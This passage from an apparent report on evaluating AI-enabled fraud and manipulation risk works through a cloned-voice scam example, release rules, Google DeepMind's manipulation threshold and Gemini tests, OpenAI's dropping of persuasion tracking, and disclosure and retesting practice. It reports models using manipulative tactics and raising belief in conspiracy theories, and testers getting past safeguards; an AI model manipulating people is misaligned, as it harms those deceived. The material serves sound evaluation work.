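The estimated loss ranges from $40,000 when all three inputs are low, which the ring would have taken without the tool, to 50 times that amount when all three are high. Within these ranges, the success rate affects the estimate least, although it is the input that experiments on people measure. More research on the number of calls would narrow the estimate more than another experiment on belief would.

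The inputs also affect each other. If calls increase fivefold, banks and families may become warier and the success rate may fall. The formula can also include defences as another factor. A call-back reminder that prevented 60% of the payments would reduce the loss with the tool from $300,000 to $120,000, which is still three times the original figure.

A total in dollars leaves out a victim's fear and shame, and any loss of trust in genuine calls. It seems better to report these separately, because adding them in would make the total depend mostly on the prices chosen for them.

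### When the evidence does not settle the matter

Even with a good estimate, the company needs a rule for deciding whether to release the product, preferably one it wrote before seeing the results. Here are some of the invented findings about the cloned-voice call side by side.

| Finding | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usable clones with safeguards off | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| Prohibited requests fulfilled | 12 of 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% |
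| Extra attempted payments, clone against actor | 2 percentage points | −2 to +6 points |
| Increase in calls | Fivefold | None, because it is a guess |

The interval for extra payments includes values on both sides of the evaluator's one-point threshold, so the experiment has not answered the question.

The rule should therefore also cover inconclusive results. If the company releases the product unless a test proves it dangerous, a small experiment favours release, because small experiments rarely produce enough evidence to prove danger. If the company waits for proof of safety, it may never release anything. When results are inconclusive, it could instead run the larger experiment, require a live consent check, or begin with a few hundred verified customers and count how often they attempt misuse.

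### Google's threshold for manipulation

Several AI companies have published rules of this kind for their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies. One element they share is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must take new precautions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings through its interactions with people, and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Additional harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this level in September 2025, and the April 2026 version still labels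 it exploratory.

Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, which should provide warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by adjusting the threshold.

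Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It may take into account how widely it will release the model and how often similar misuse has happened. It may also consider whether rival models are equally capable but less protected, although the framework uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

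Most cloned-voice fraud would fall outside this threshold. The threshold concerns people's interactions with the model, so it might cover an AI agent that conducts the whole call, but probably not a fraudster who speaks through a cloned voice. The harm must also be severe, which $260,000 from one fraud ring presumably is not. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm in some areas, but not for manipulation.

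Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. Google tested 610 people much as Akbulut and colleagues did in their policy experiments. It compared chatbots with cards and recorded donations and petition signatures.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models influenced people significantly more than the cards did on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold, that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and that it could be released. Outside testers also sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses.

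The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because the account of the manipulation test gives no figure for the alert threshold. The lack of a significant difference between the models is also weak evidence that they are equally manipulative. Of the 610 participants, 421 were in the chatbot groups. If they were split evenly between the two models, and about half of people change their behaviour, the study would have missed a real difference of ten percentage points nearly half the time.

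The results reported for this decision came from participants in the UK. When Akbulut and colleagues later experimented with the same model, its advantage over the cards was largest in finance, and participants in India responded differently. A test of donations and petitions in one country was therefore a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes independent external testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate parts for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but none for manipulation.

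### Whether to track persuasion at all

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion. The original version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of Google's document, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, but version 2, published in April 2025, dropped it. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking, which included that the harm be severe, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

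The computer scientist Oren Etzioni called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies AI and society, objected that the change ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people who know little about AI.

Later experiments give some support to both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Several models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy reported greater trust in AI than those who heard the case against. These findings are a reason to keep measuring this risk. But later corrections reversed the effect, which fits OpenAI's view that such harm can be undone,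 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories even though the company had dropped the category.

OpenAI's case is weaker on measurement, because Google's experiments show that a developer can measure at least part of a model's ability to manipulate people. It is harder to test whether the harm could be severe, and the two companies' different choices seem to depend mainly on that question.

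The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice limits developers' choice over which risks to assess. This voluntary code from July 2025, which is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, requires signatories to assess four risks for their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI and Google have both signed, so OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that its own framework had stopped tracking.

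The Code leaves each company to define its own risk tiers, so two signatories could get the same result and reach different decisions. Its assessment of these risks also covers only general-purpose models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A small, specialised voice cloner would normally not be covered, although it may be more useful than a much larger language model for calling the grandfather.

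### Who can test what

No single organisation can collect all the evidence. In the next table, "deployer" means a company that builds a product on somebody else's model.

| Party | Tests it can run | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model with safeguards off, refusals, random samples of accounts | What happens to a clip after the customer downloads it |
| Deployer | Its own consent and account checks, trials with novice users | The model's training, misuse through other products |
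| Platform, phone company or bank | How many attempts reach people, whether warnings stop payments | Which tool the deceiver used |
| Public body | National surveys and loss statistics, comparisons between companies | The model's inner workings, unless the law or the developer gives access |

These parties need to share data to work out, for example, the number of calls in the harm estimate. The developer knows how many clones its customers make, the phone company may notice a rise in suspicious calls, and the bank knows how many customers dispute a payment. An investigator would have to combine their records to learn whether a rise in one of these led to a rise in the others. A public body is the natural choice to do this, because the companies may be competitors and the records contain private information.

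When a developer and a deployer divide up the testing, a safeguard can go untested because each assumes the other has tested it. A deployer may rely on the developer's refusal tests even though its own instructions have changed how the model responds. The developer may assume that the deployer checks for consent. Their contract should specify who tests each safeguard in the finished product, and the deployer should rerun at least a short version of the developer's tests.

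### What to disclose

Reporting standards are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Its draft guidance covers automated tests of language models, not experiments on people.

A report on deceptive misuse should give at least enough detail for readers to redo the main calculations: the misuse scenario, the comparison, the number of attempts or participants, and the raw counts behind each percentage. If Gressel and colleagues had reported four more counts from their trial of scam partners, readers could have worked out whether the AI agent's lead was significant. The report should also include the product version, the settings, the dates, the safeguards in force and how much effort testers put into getting past them. If an LLM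 judge scored the outputs, the report should give the judge's error rates alongside the results.

The published results should give the threshold as a number and the date the company chose it. They should also state who ran and paid for the tests, whether the company could veto publication, and which media, languages and groups of people the tests left out. A single overall score is harmless in a summary that also gives the separate results. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, told GovCIO Media & Research that one number is "often insufficient" for systems this complex, and ARIA's scores let readers trace the total back to individual answers.

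The public version should omit some details, such as a working method of getting past a consent check. The evaluator can give these to the developer and the relevant authority and publish only the success rate. Similarly, under Google's framework, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information about the model, the test results and its plans with governments where this would help. The word "aims" makes this a weaker commitment than a duty to report.

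### When to test again

Google repeats its full assessment when a new version of a model could undermine the earlier case for release because it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. It also monitors models after release and may revise its conclusions in response to incidents.

A retest trigger based on ability would miss some of the changes that matter most for fraud. If the price of the voice-cloning product fell from $20 to $2, the clones would sound the same, but the number of calls could rise from 1,000 to 5,000. Higher usage limits, a free trial, or a built-in phone line could have a similar effect. Other changes that should prompt a retest are a new language, a shorter minimum recording, a weaker consent check, a newly published way around the safeguards, and the release or theft of the model's weights. Changes outside the product can matter too, such as banks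 dropping a warning that the original estimate relied on.

The retest need not repeat everything. After a price cut, the company should estimate the number of calls again, and after a change to the filter, it should run new refusal tests on both prohibited and legitimate requests. Changing the product's underlying model could affect every result, so the company should then start again from the capability tests.

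Misuse found after release can also trigger retesting. Suppose that reviewers find 8 fraudsters in a random sample of 10,000 accounts in one quarter and 16 in the next (invented figures). If the rate of fraud had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. This is too weak to prove that fraud has doubled, but it justifies rerunning 300 requests, because a false alarm would waste a few days' work, while a missed increase could cost many families $2,000 each.
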